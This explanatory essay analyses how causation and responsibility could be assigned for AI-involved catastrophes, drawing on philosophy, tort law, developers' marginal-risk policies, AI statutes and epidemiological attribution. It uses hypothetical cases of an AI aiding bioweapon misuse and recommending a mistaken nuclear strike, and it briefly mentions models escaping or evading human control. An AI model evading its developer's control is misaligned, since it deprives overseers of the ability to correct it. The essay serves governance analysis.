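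The Halpern–Pearl definition starts with variables that equal 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let A and B stand for the group receiving help from each model, and P for the pandemic. When either model is enough,

P = max(A, B).

For Model A's help to count as a cause, both the help and the pandemic must have happened. There must also be a change to the other variables that would make the pandemic depend on A. Setting B to 0 does this, because P is then 1 if A is 1 and 0 if A is 0. The change is allowed only if the pandemic still occurs under it when A has its actual value, even if we restore events along the causal path to their actual values. Model A's help meets these conditions, and by symmetry so does Model B's. A last condition excludes irrelevant details, so "Model A helped and somebody sneezed" does not count as a cause.

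The further check matters most in the case of pre-emption. Here the equations must separate the release of a model from its use:

- the group uses Model A if its developer releases it;
- it uses Model B if its developer releases it and the group is not using Model A;
- the pandemic occurs if the group uses either.

In reality, both models were available and the group used only Model A. If we hold fixed the fact that the group did not use Model B and imagine that Model A was never released, there is no pandemic, so Model A's release was a cause. To make the pandemic depend on Model B's release, we have to imagine that Model A was never released. But if we then restore the fact that the group did not use Model B, there is no pandemic even though Model B is available. Model B's release therefore fails the check and was not a cause.

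This verdict depends on which variables the equations include. If they included only the two releases and the pandemic, the AI models would look interchangeable and both releases would count as causes. Halpern considers this dependence a strength, because people who disagree about causes can then argue about which causal model describes the events better. For AI, settling that argument may require evidence investigators lack, such as logs showing which systems a group consulted and what it learned from each.

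### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern–Pearl causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended it with a degree of responsibility,

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends directly on the cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so N is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch sides before any one vote matters, and each supporter's responsibility falls to 1/6.

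The table applies this measure to versions of the pandemic case. In the third row, Model A's responsibility is 1 because the calculation requires no changes to what actually happened. It only holds fixed the fact that the group did not use Model B.

| What the group does | But-for causes | Causes under NESS and Halpern–Pearl | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both models and needs both | Both | Both | 1 each |
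| Uses both, and either is enough | Neither | Both | 1/2 each |
| Uses Model A, with Model B as a backup | Neither | Model A | Model A 1, Model B 0 |
| Uses five models, any one of which is enough | None | All five | 1/5 each |

These degrees are not shares of the harm. In the 6–5 election they add up to 6, not 1, so nobody could use them to divide a death toll among AI developers. But they seem to track how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes a test by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did.

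Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what someone knew or should have known. They define it as the degree of responsibility that the person should have expected to have. In Halpern's example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame of 1/10. AI developers are in a similar position before a release if they cannot tell whose model a terrorist will choose.

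### Too many causes

Electricity and the invention of computers are both but-for causes in the war case, because without either one, no AI system could have recommended a strike. Clarke and colleagues' definition excludes them by considering only decisions about AI, but it doesn't establish which of the war's many other but-for causes deserve mention, such as nuclear weapons, the collision at sea and the president's order. Someone who applied the same definition to nuclear weapons could count the war as a nuclear catastrophe with equal justification.

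The fixes for overdetermination make this problem worse, because they add causes without removing any that passed the but-for test. An individual inventor of computing might fail that test, since somebody else would probably have made the same discovery a few years later. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the inventor as a cause again, just as it does Suzy. Grading responsibility does not help either, because the war already depends on electricity without any other change, so electricity gets the maximum score of 1.

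Halpern discusses a similar problem with a fire started by lightning, which also needs oxygen to burn. Lawyers usually call the lightning a cause and the oxygen a condition. He suggests that one way to understand this is to treat conditions as background assumptions of the causal model. On Mount Everest, where oxygen is scarce, an investigator might reasonably treat it as a possible cause instead. The choice of background depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Someone writing safety rules for military AI can take electricity for granted, because no government is considering whether to abolish it, but should treat the decision to automate cyber responses as a possible cause. Courts narrow the list of causes further by asking whether a but-for cause was close enough to the harm.

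### Marginal risk in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers use a forward-looking test similar to the but-for test when they decide how strictly to protect a new model. They estimate the model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk in some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the AI models of some earlier year, and the company's own previous model, but focuses on comparisons with competitors' models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and at least six of these referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly.

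Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to a literal but-for test. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a strict reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download, and Amazon compared models with existing tools such as internet search.

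In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework*. Under this section, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

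Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also argued that some protections have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic's policy changed more fundamentally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. But it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others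 from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report when marginal risk plays a major part in the decision.

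### The case for comparing with rivals

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. OpenAI similarly argues that a competitor's unprotected system limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing to provide it may inconvenience legitimate users without protecting anyone.

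Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Researchers can give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do on a task. They have no comparable way to observe how often a model will lead to a global catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally favors marginal measures where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

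*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download and modify. A model adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and widely available. However, the framework warns that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model's capabilities with those already available. It also warns that a comparison made on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because later modifications may weaken the model's protections.

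### How every developer can pass while the total rises

*Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post critical of the practice, argues that it lets each company excuse itself by pointing to the others. A commenter who thought the post's own arithmetic too simple supplied a better example. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whichever does so first determines what happens, and there is a 90% chance that its system does kill everyone. With n developers, the probability of extinction is

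0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

The risk is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. Each of the three can correctly calculate that withdrawing would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. Their marginal contributions add up to less than 9 points, although the total risk is about 89%. A rule that no developer may add more than 3 points would allow all three to continue.

Extinction in this example is like the case in which Suzy's rock arrives first. The developer whose system kills everyone is the cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1, even if a competitor's system would have done the same a month later. Before anyone knows who will be first, each of three similar developers has a 29.76% chance of being that cause. That chance is the developer's degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition, and it is about ten times the developer's marginal risk.

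The gap almost disappears when the risks are small and independent. If each of two models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control, the total is 1.99%, and removing either one nearly halves it. A developer who calculates marginal risk correctly therefore can't use it as an excuse. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about accidents, noting that if a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second such model exposes more people. The claim that another dangerous model adds little risk is most plausible for deliberate misuse, where one model can substitute for another.

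Even then, it depends on assumptions that may be false. Attackers would have to know that the competitor's model can help them and be able to switch to it easily. They would also have to gain nothing from using two models together, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. A company would also have to assess its competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, often without access to the relevant information. Even its own models are hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

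The baseline can also rise, because each release becomes part of what is already available and the next model is judged only by what it adds. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases can reach about 2.6 times its starting level, even though no single release raised it by more than 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons a slippery slope when developers apply them to successive open-weight releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, which makes a gradual rise in total risk harder to notice.

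A fixed baseline prevents this drift. In its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases cannot make a new model look safer. But the comparison becomes less informative about what one more release would change, which a company may want to know when deciding whether to release a model.

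A marginal calculation also assumes that competitors' behaviour is fixed, but it may depend on what the company does. If one developer weakens its safeguards, the others compare their own risk with a more dangerous baseline, which gives them a reason to weaken theirs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy work in the opposite direction. For example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will delay its own development as long as necessary to match them.

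In the three-developer example, a government that can regulate all the developers can instead compare the world in which all of them build the dangerous system with one in which none does. The difference is the full 89 percentage points.

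## Proximate cause: when human decisions stand between AI and the deaths

Courts regularly face too many but-for causes, so they add a second test. To win damages for an injury in England or America, a claimant must usually show that the defendant's conduct was both a but-for cause and a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Tony Honoré gives an example in an older entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up to murder someone. The victim would have lived but for the doctor's mistake, yet the doctor is not responsible for the murder.

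People outside court also treat only some of the factors behind an event as its causes. Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that judges rely on distinctions already present in everyday causal judgments. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they were especially interested in how people decide which of the factors necessary for an effect count as causes. Honoré thinks this selection protects our sense of who we are. If every but-for cause counted equally, a student's success in an exam would belong just as much to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible, and nobody would have achievements or failures of their own.

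### Directness, foreseeability and deliberate acts

Lawyers have no agreed definition of a proximate cause. Michael Moore's current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual formulas, including that the cause must be direct, that it must not be remote from its effect, that it must make the harm more probable, and that the actor must have been able to foresee the harm. Lawyers often treat these as synonyms, although decided cases show that they are not. Directness, foreseeability and the absence of a later deliberate act lead to different answers about the war and the pandemic.

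Directness depends on how many steps separate the cause from the harm, and how far apart they are in time and space. In the war case, the AI system's recommendation reaches the president minutes before the launch, with one human decision in between. The recommendation is a fairly direct cause of the first explosions and a less direct cause of the famine that kills most of the victims. In the pandemic case, the model's advice comes before the laboratory work, the release and two years of infection, so the link is less direct.

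Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected. A company that supplies software for ranking military options can foresee that it will sometimes misread a defensive move and that a commander will believe it. The developer in the pandemic case clearly foresaw the danger, since it tried to block such requests. Both companies therefore meet this criterion. Honoré points out that foreseeability is not really a causal criterion and can apply only to human conduct. We may use it to decide whether the developer should answer for the deaths, but not whether the model caused them.

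The criterion most associated with Hart and Honoré is that a later, free and deliberate act can "break" the causal chain. They meant that the most persuasive explanations point to something abnormal, or to an act intended to bring the outcome about, not that there is a physical gap in the sequence of events. Once we have traced a death to a murderer, for example, we rarely blame the shop that sold the knife.

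Moore describes when courts in the Anglo-American tradition treat a later human act in this way. The later actor must contribute significantly to the harm, for reasons the defendant did not supply, and must be highly culpable, usually because they intended the harm or were reckless about it. They must also be a responsible person, in control of their own body, and not acting under threats, natural necessity or a legal duty.

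The group in the pandemic case meets every condition. Its members wanted to kill before they consulted the model, and nobody forced them. Under a legal maxim, no harm is too remote if someone intended it, so their acts remain a proximate cause of deaths on other continents two years later. The model's help is not a proximate cause of those deaths on this criterion.

The president's order in the war case probably does not break the causal chain. The president gave the order because of the AI system's mistaken assessment, and a president who believes that missiles are about to arrive is acting under something close to necessity. A prosecutor might call it reckless to trust the system on such a matter, but that would satisfy only the condition about culpability, not the one about motive.

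The famine raises a different problem because the intervening event is a volcanic eruption. Moore describes two relevant rules. A freakishly large natural event that comes after the defendant's act can relieve the defendant of liability, but a weakness that already existed when the defendant acted does not, however unusual it is. In *Regina v. Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment because of her religion and died. In 1975 the English Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction on the ground that an attacker must take the victim as he finds her. Applied to the famine, the first rule excuses those who weakened the institutions, because the eruption came later. Under the second, the weakened institutions are a condition that already existed when the volcano erupted. The order of events therefore favours the eruption as the cause under both rules.

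| Criterion | War: AI recommends a strike | Pandemic: AI helps the group | Famine: AI weakens institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link to the deaths | Fairly direct | Less direct | Indirect |
| Foreseeable harm | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but not the particular eruption |
| No later act or event that breaks the chain | Probably satisfied | Not satisfied | Probably not satisfied |

### Should the attackers' choice excuse the developer?

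Some legal theorists, whom Honoré calls causal minimalists, deny that the rules about later interventions concern causation. They believe that only cause in fact has an objective answer, and that the rest is a decision about who should bear the loss. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives the wrong treatment. Hart and Honoré would consider whether the mistreatment was abnormal enough to break the causal chain between the driver's carelessness and the further harm. The minimalists would ask instead whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of medical mistakes.

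Richard Posner, an American judge and economist of law, suggested placing responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. In the pandemic case, that might be the developer, which could perhaps have improved its safeguards at modest cost. The threat of paying damages would hardly deter people planning mass murder.

Other theories rely on probability. The physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed in 1886 that something is an "adequate" cause of harm only if it significantly raised the objective probability of that harm, and German civil courts long followed this theory. In Honoré's example, someone wrongfully blocks a path, and a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, blocking the path was an adequate cause. But if someone delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane and dies when it crashes, the delay was not an adequate cause,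 because the later plane was no more likely to crash than the earlier one.

By this standard, the model in the pandemic case is an adequate cause if the group would otherwise have worked without AI. If a rival's model would have given the group nearly as much help, the answer is less clear. Honoré observes that choosing what information to base the probability on is a matter of policy. Choosing whether to compare the model with no AI or with a rival's model is also a matter of policy.

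A similar rule helps with the AI warning systems that prevent two nuclear wars and start one. According to Moore, courts do not treat an act as the cause of a harm if it lowered the probability of that harm, even if the harm would not have happened without the act. Installing the warning systems would not count as the cause of the war, because it made war less likely overall. The false alarm would still count, because it raised the probability of war.

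Probability alone does not settle cases of deliberate misuse. If a passer-by throws the walker into the canal, people naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by, even if the blocked path made such an attack more likely. Many Anglo-American writers therefore limit a defendant's responsibility to the kinds of harm whose risk the defendant increased. The newer American Restatement, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars, has a version of this rule. As quoted in a torts textbook from Open Casebook, it limits liability to harms resulting from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (legally wrongful). The Restatement also replaces the phrase "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", partly because a legally proximate cause is often not the nearest one in space or time.

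Much then depends on how we describe the risk. Honoré wonders whether the risk of falling into a canal is different from the risk of being pushed. The risk is easier to describe for a general-purpose AI model. If it is wrongful to release one without adequate safeguards against biological misuse, the main reason is that malicious people may use it. The safeguards exist to prevent deliberate attacks, so it would be strange if the attackers' malice excused a developer who released the model without adequate ones.

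The law also has other ways to hold people responsible for what someone else freely does, such as rules against helping, advising or encouraging wrongdoers. Under these rules, an accomplice can be guilty even if the killer's decision broke the causal chain. But an AI developer that tried to prevent the crime is not much like a willing accomplice. Moore denies that complicity is causation, while the philosopher John Gardner argued that it is.

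### Substantial factors and material contributions

Any test that requires a clear before and after is difficult to apply to advice. The president in the war case had the AI recommendation, news of the cyberattacks, a damaged warning network and years of suspicion about the enemy. Even the president might not know whether the decision would have been different without any one of these. Honoré notes that this is common when people act on advice. We may know only that all the reasons together were enough to persuade them.

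Some courts and theorists therefore use a standard that allows for degrees, asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm or "contributed" to it. This works well when several fires or sources of pollution merge. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources in his workshop, only one of which was his employer's fault. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords still held the employer liable, because that dust had made a material (more than trivial) contribution to the disease.

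In the war case, the AI recommendation would probably count as a material contribution, even if nobody could establish what the president would have done without it. The model's help in the pandemic case would also count unless the group gained almost nothing from it. AI's effect on institutions might count too, if investigators could show that it did more than trivial damage to the response. This standard covers more cases than Hart and Honoré's criterion because a contributor does not have to be the last responsible person in the chain.

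Critics object that the contribution standard presupposes an independent understanding of what a cause is. To tell whether the AI system contributed to the president's decision, we still have to work out how the president might have decided without it, or which reasons together were sufficient for the decision. A finding of material contribution also doesn't measure anyone's share of the harm. Moore notes that when several people's acts combine to cause an injury, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it.

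### How people choose "the" cause

If legal causation rests on everyday judgment, experiments can examine how that judgment works. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe discuss a story in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. The department allows administrative assistants to take them but expects professors to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one pen, and the receptionist then has none to write down an important message. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

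People might have named the person they blamed, as Alicke found with the speeding driver. Hitchcock and Knobe tried to separate the two explanations with a story that ended well. A hospital patient can receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor sign a form. The doctor signs against hospital policy, the pharmacist signs properly, and the patient recovers. Participants still considered the doctor more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist, though there was no harm to blame anyone for. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people pay most attention to alternatives in which a normal event replaces an abnormal one, and that this is useful because abnormal events are often the ones worth changing.

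Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe found an exception in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017). In one of their stories, two employees arrive at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions, one of them has orders to stay away. Participants saw him as more of a cause for breaking those orders when the detector needed two people to set it off, but as less of a cause when one person was enough.

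Their model explains both results by supposing that people imagine normal situations more often than abnormal ones. Let c stand for how readily people imagine the factor they are judging, and a for how readily they imagine the other factor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When the outcome needs both factors,

causal strength = (1 − c) + c × a.

The first term covers imagined situations where the factor is absent and the outcome does not occur. The second covers those where both factors are present. When either factor alone is enough, removing one does not change the outcome, so only the second term adds to the factor's score, and its causal strength is c.

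Suppose the war needed both the AI recommendation and the other state's decision to move its launchers, and that decision was unusual, so a is 0.2. If military AI advice is new and c is 0.1, the recommendation's causal strength is 0.92. If such advice becomes routine and c rises to 0.9, the recommendation's causal strength falls to 0.28. The AI system would have played the same part in events, but people would be much less inclined to call it the cause. They would look instead for something unusual, such as the launcher movements or an officer who failed to query the recommendation.

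If moving launchers were also routine, with a at 0.9 and c still at 0.9, the recommendation's causal strength would be 0.91 instead of 0.28. One person's abnormal act therefore makes another person's normal act look like less of a cause. Kominsky and colleagues had reported this effect in *Causal superseding* (2015). It resembles the legal rule about intervening acts, and it suggests that people judging the pandemic case would see the model as less of a cause because the group's actions were so extraordinary.

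When either of two AI models would have been enough on its own, the prediction reverses. A model released in violation of industry standards would look like less of a cause than one released normally, so how much a model looks like a cause is a poor basis for deciding which release to prevent.

Researchers disagree about what these experiments measure. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argued in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (2016) that when participants are asked who "caused" an outcome, they often answer as if asked who is accountable for it, so their answers may change while their understanding of the causes stays the same. Tobias Gerstenberg and Icard replied to this kind of objection in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (2020) by showing participants animations of colliding objects. The same patterns appeared, although the objects could not break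 a moral rule. Accountability probably affects answers about people, but it does not explain the whole effect.

No experiment in this group followed opinion about AI over several decades, so the prediction that AI will fade into the background is an extrapolation. Laws and professional rules could also slow that change, because "normal" covers what people ought to do as well as what they usually do. If militaries strictly required officers to check every AI warning, leaving one unchecked would remain abnormal however often officers did it. But if AI advice became common and officially recommended, survey respondents could attribute fewer disasters to AI while the excess risk from AI stayed the same or grew.

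### Causal wording in current laws

Legislators writing AI rules have to choose causal wording before anyone knows what a catastrophe will look like. Their wording differs mainly in how it treats human decisions that come between the AI system and the harm.

| Rule | Causal words | Human act in between |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | "materially contribute" | No special condition in the definition |
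| New York, RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | Harm counts only under three further conditions |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | "materially contribute" | No special condition in the definition |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Draft guidance includes a doctor misled by AI |

SB 53, California's law on the most capable "frontier" AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with such a model "will materially contribute" to specified harms (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition does not require the model to be the main or final cause of the harm.

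New York began with a more elaborate rule. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of a developer's activities only if three conditions were met. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the actor's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce that conduct by reasonable means, such as a different design or better security.

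This clause started from Hart and Honoré's idea that a human act breaks the chain of causation, then allowed the chain to be restored. In the pandemic case, the developer might have conceded that its model was a substantial factor but argued that mass murder was a possible but not probable consequence of releasing it. The parties could also have argued at length about whether a better safeguard would have stopped the group. The clause applied to people who were not at fault, so the mistaken president in the war case would also have been an intervening human actor.

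New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and drops the clause on intervening actors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

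A developer in New York can argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for an alleged harm. The amended act keeps that provision from the original but does not specify when the argument should succeed. It also leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a court hearing an ordinary injury claim could still apply the traditional rules of proximate cause.

The amended definition limits the routes by which harm may occur instead of setting a general test of closeness. The model must provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The pandemic case fits the first route. Advising a president to launch existing missiles is much less clearly assistance in "releasing" a nuclear weapon. The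 cyberattacks in the war case might fit the second route, but the definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The slow decline of institutions fits none of the routes, even if AI contributed materially to the famine.

The definition also excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. When the danger comes from information, a developer can therefore defend its release by pointing to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by pointing to a rival's chatbot.

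The European Union's AI Act uses broader causal language, defining a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including a person's death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this with a but-for test, under which an incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

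The guidance counts secondary effects as indirect causation. In one example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on that analysis to make a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The physician's decision does not break the chain of causation, just as the president's would not under Moore's conditions. The guidance limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents due to unexpected use or unexpected user errors.

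The words "in its concrete form" also help with backup causes. If the group in the pandemic case had used Model B instead of Model A, the pandemic would probably have begun on a different day, perhaps with a different pathogen. Model A's help is therefore a but-for cause of that particular pandemic, even though some pandemic would have happened anyway. But trivial influences on the details of a harm could pass the same test. For example, a delivery driver who delayed the group by an hour might also be a but-for cause of that pandemic.

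The draft covers only AI systems that the EU classifies as high-risk, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The examples show how the Commission understands indirect causation, but they would therefore not settle the war or pandemic case. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. Under those rules, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough for a report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

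Bills about compensation tend to keep the older vocabulary of proximate cause. A 2025 proposal in the Rhode Island General Assembly would have made developers strictly liable (liable even if they had been careful) for certain injuries "factually and proximately caused" by an AI model. It covered conduct by the model that its user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated. It would not have covered an attack like the one in the pandemic case, because the users intended it.

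### Harm "directly caused" by a model

Companies' own safety policies have also used narrow causal language. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*). The definition therefore required the model to be both a direct cause and a but-for cause of the devastation.

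Kasirzadeh argues that this wording leaves out indirect and contributing causes. Developing advanced AI could start an international arms race and make conflict more likely, or AI-driven misinformation could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. She also warns that focusing on individual models misses their combined effects. Attackers might combine several models that are each safe alone, and widespread automation might produce a catastrophe without any single system contributing much.

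It is unclear how much Anthropic meant "directly" to exclude. The same policy named misuse as one of its two main sources of catastrophic risk, along with AI systems acting autonomously. Misuse always involves a human decision, so Anthropic cannot have meant to exclude every catastrophe that involves one. On a sensible reading, the definition would cover the pandemic case if the model's help was essential. It would still exclude Kasirzadeh's arms race, because no particular output of a particular model leads to the war.

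The policy she criticised is no longer in force. The 2026 version requires significant absolute risks to be acknowledged, which weakens the role of the but-for condition. That requirement does not by itself bring arms races or loss of trust into the assessment, and someone still has to decide which routes to catastrophe to include.

There is a good case for keeping that list short when a policy determines whether a company may release a model. Researchers can measure how much a model helps volunteers with a laboratory task, but not how much its release raises the chance of war. Kasirzadeh proposes using causal analysis to simulate the chains of events that might lead to a catastrophe. She concedes that predicting long-term indirect effects is enormously complex and that any such simulation would need rigorous testing. A release rule based on unreliable simulations might block harmless models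 and allow dangerous ones.

Narrow wording also assigns each duty to someone who can carry it out. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, monitor users, or delay a release. It has much less power over whether two governments trust each other. If its policy forbade any release that might contribute to international tension, the developer would probably stop releasing models or find a way to ignore the rule.

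This defence does not apply to every indirect effect. A leading developer, for example, has some influence over an arms race through the timing of its releases and what it tells governments. How easily a danger can be measured is also a poor guide to its size. If companies assess only the risks they can test, and governments treat those assessments as estimates of the total risk from AI, nobody will account for the risks that companies cannot test.

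The best causal wording therefore depends on what a rule requires people to do. The Commission intends incident reports to provide early warning, so a broad definition makes sense, because an unnecessary report does little harm while a missed one could hide a pattern. A rule that stops a release does much more harm when it is wrong, so it should require a closer and more testable causal link. Governments or other bodies that can act on arms races and failing institutions then need explicit responsibility for them, because a company won't address them even if it follows its own narrow policy perfectly.

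## Dividing one total risk among several causes

Legal tests of causation give a yes or no answer about one event, but a government dividing its budget between AI safety, arms control and public health needs to know how much of the total risk involves AI, weapons and disease. Epidemiologists have worked on a similar problem for decades because most diseases have several causes, and the measures they use apply to catastrophes with little change.

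### Excess risk, relative risk and attributable fraction

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is p₁ with AI and p₀ in the comparison world. Then

excess risk = p₁ − p₀,

relative risk = p₁ / p₀,

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1 / (relative risk).

In the pandemic case, the AI model raised the group's chance of success from 10% to 40%. The excess risk is 30 percentage points, the relative risk is 4 and the attributable fraction is 75%. If a rival's model would already have given the group a 35% chance, the relative risk falls to about 1.14 and the attributable fraction to 12.5%.

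The attributable fraction does not show how large a risk is. If AI raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to four in a million, the fraction would also be 75%.

Climate scientists use the same measure for extreme weather and call it the fraction of attributable risk. Stott, Stone and Allen estimated in 2004 that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003, which means a fraction of at least one half. They could simulate the climate with and without human influence and compare the results with past temperatures. Nobody has a comparable model of world politics with and without AI, so p₀ has to come largely from judgment.

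### When the fraction equals the probability that AI was necessary

After a catastrophe, investigators may want to know how likely it is that AI was a but-for cause. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl prove that this probability equals the attributable fraction if the cause never prevents the effect and there is no confounding, which happens when a third factor influences both the cause and the effect.

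Confounding can distort comparisons between futures with fast and slow AI progress. In the earlier example, 30 of the 200 futures with rapid progress contained a catastrophe. That is a risk of 15%, compared with 5% in the other futures, so the attributable fraction is 67%. Suppose, however, that rivalry between great powers both speeds up AI research and makes war more likely. If progress had been slow in those 200 futures, 20 of them might still have ended in catastrophe because of the rivalry. Only 10 of the 30 catastrophes would then have depended on rapid progress, so the probability of necessity would be 33%.

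*Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* avoids this error by including Pearl's idea of an intervention in the definition. It compares the actual risk with the risk if someone set the exposure to a chosen baseline and left everything else that influences the outcome in place.

Some events may also involve real chance, so that the same conditions could lead to different outcomes. A president's decision in a crisis might be such an event. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the theory to these events and derives bounds on the probabilities of causation.

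### Why some courts look for a doubled risk

If the relative risk is 2, the attributable fraction is one half. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that their claims are more likely than not to be true, so some courts accept evidence that a product more than doubled the risk of an injury as proof that it caused the injury.

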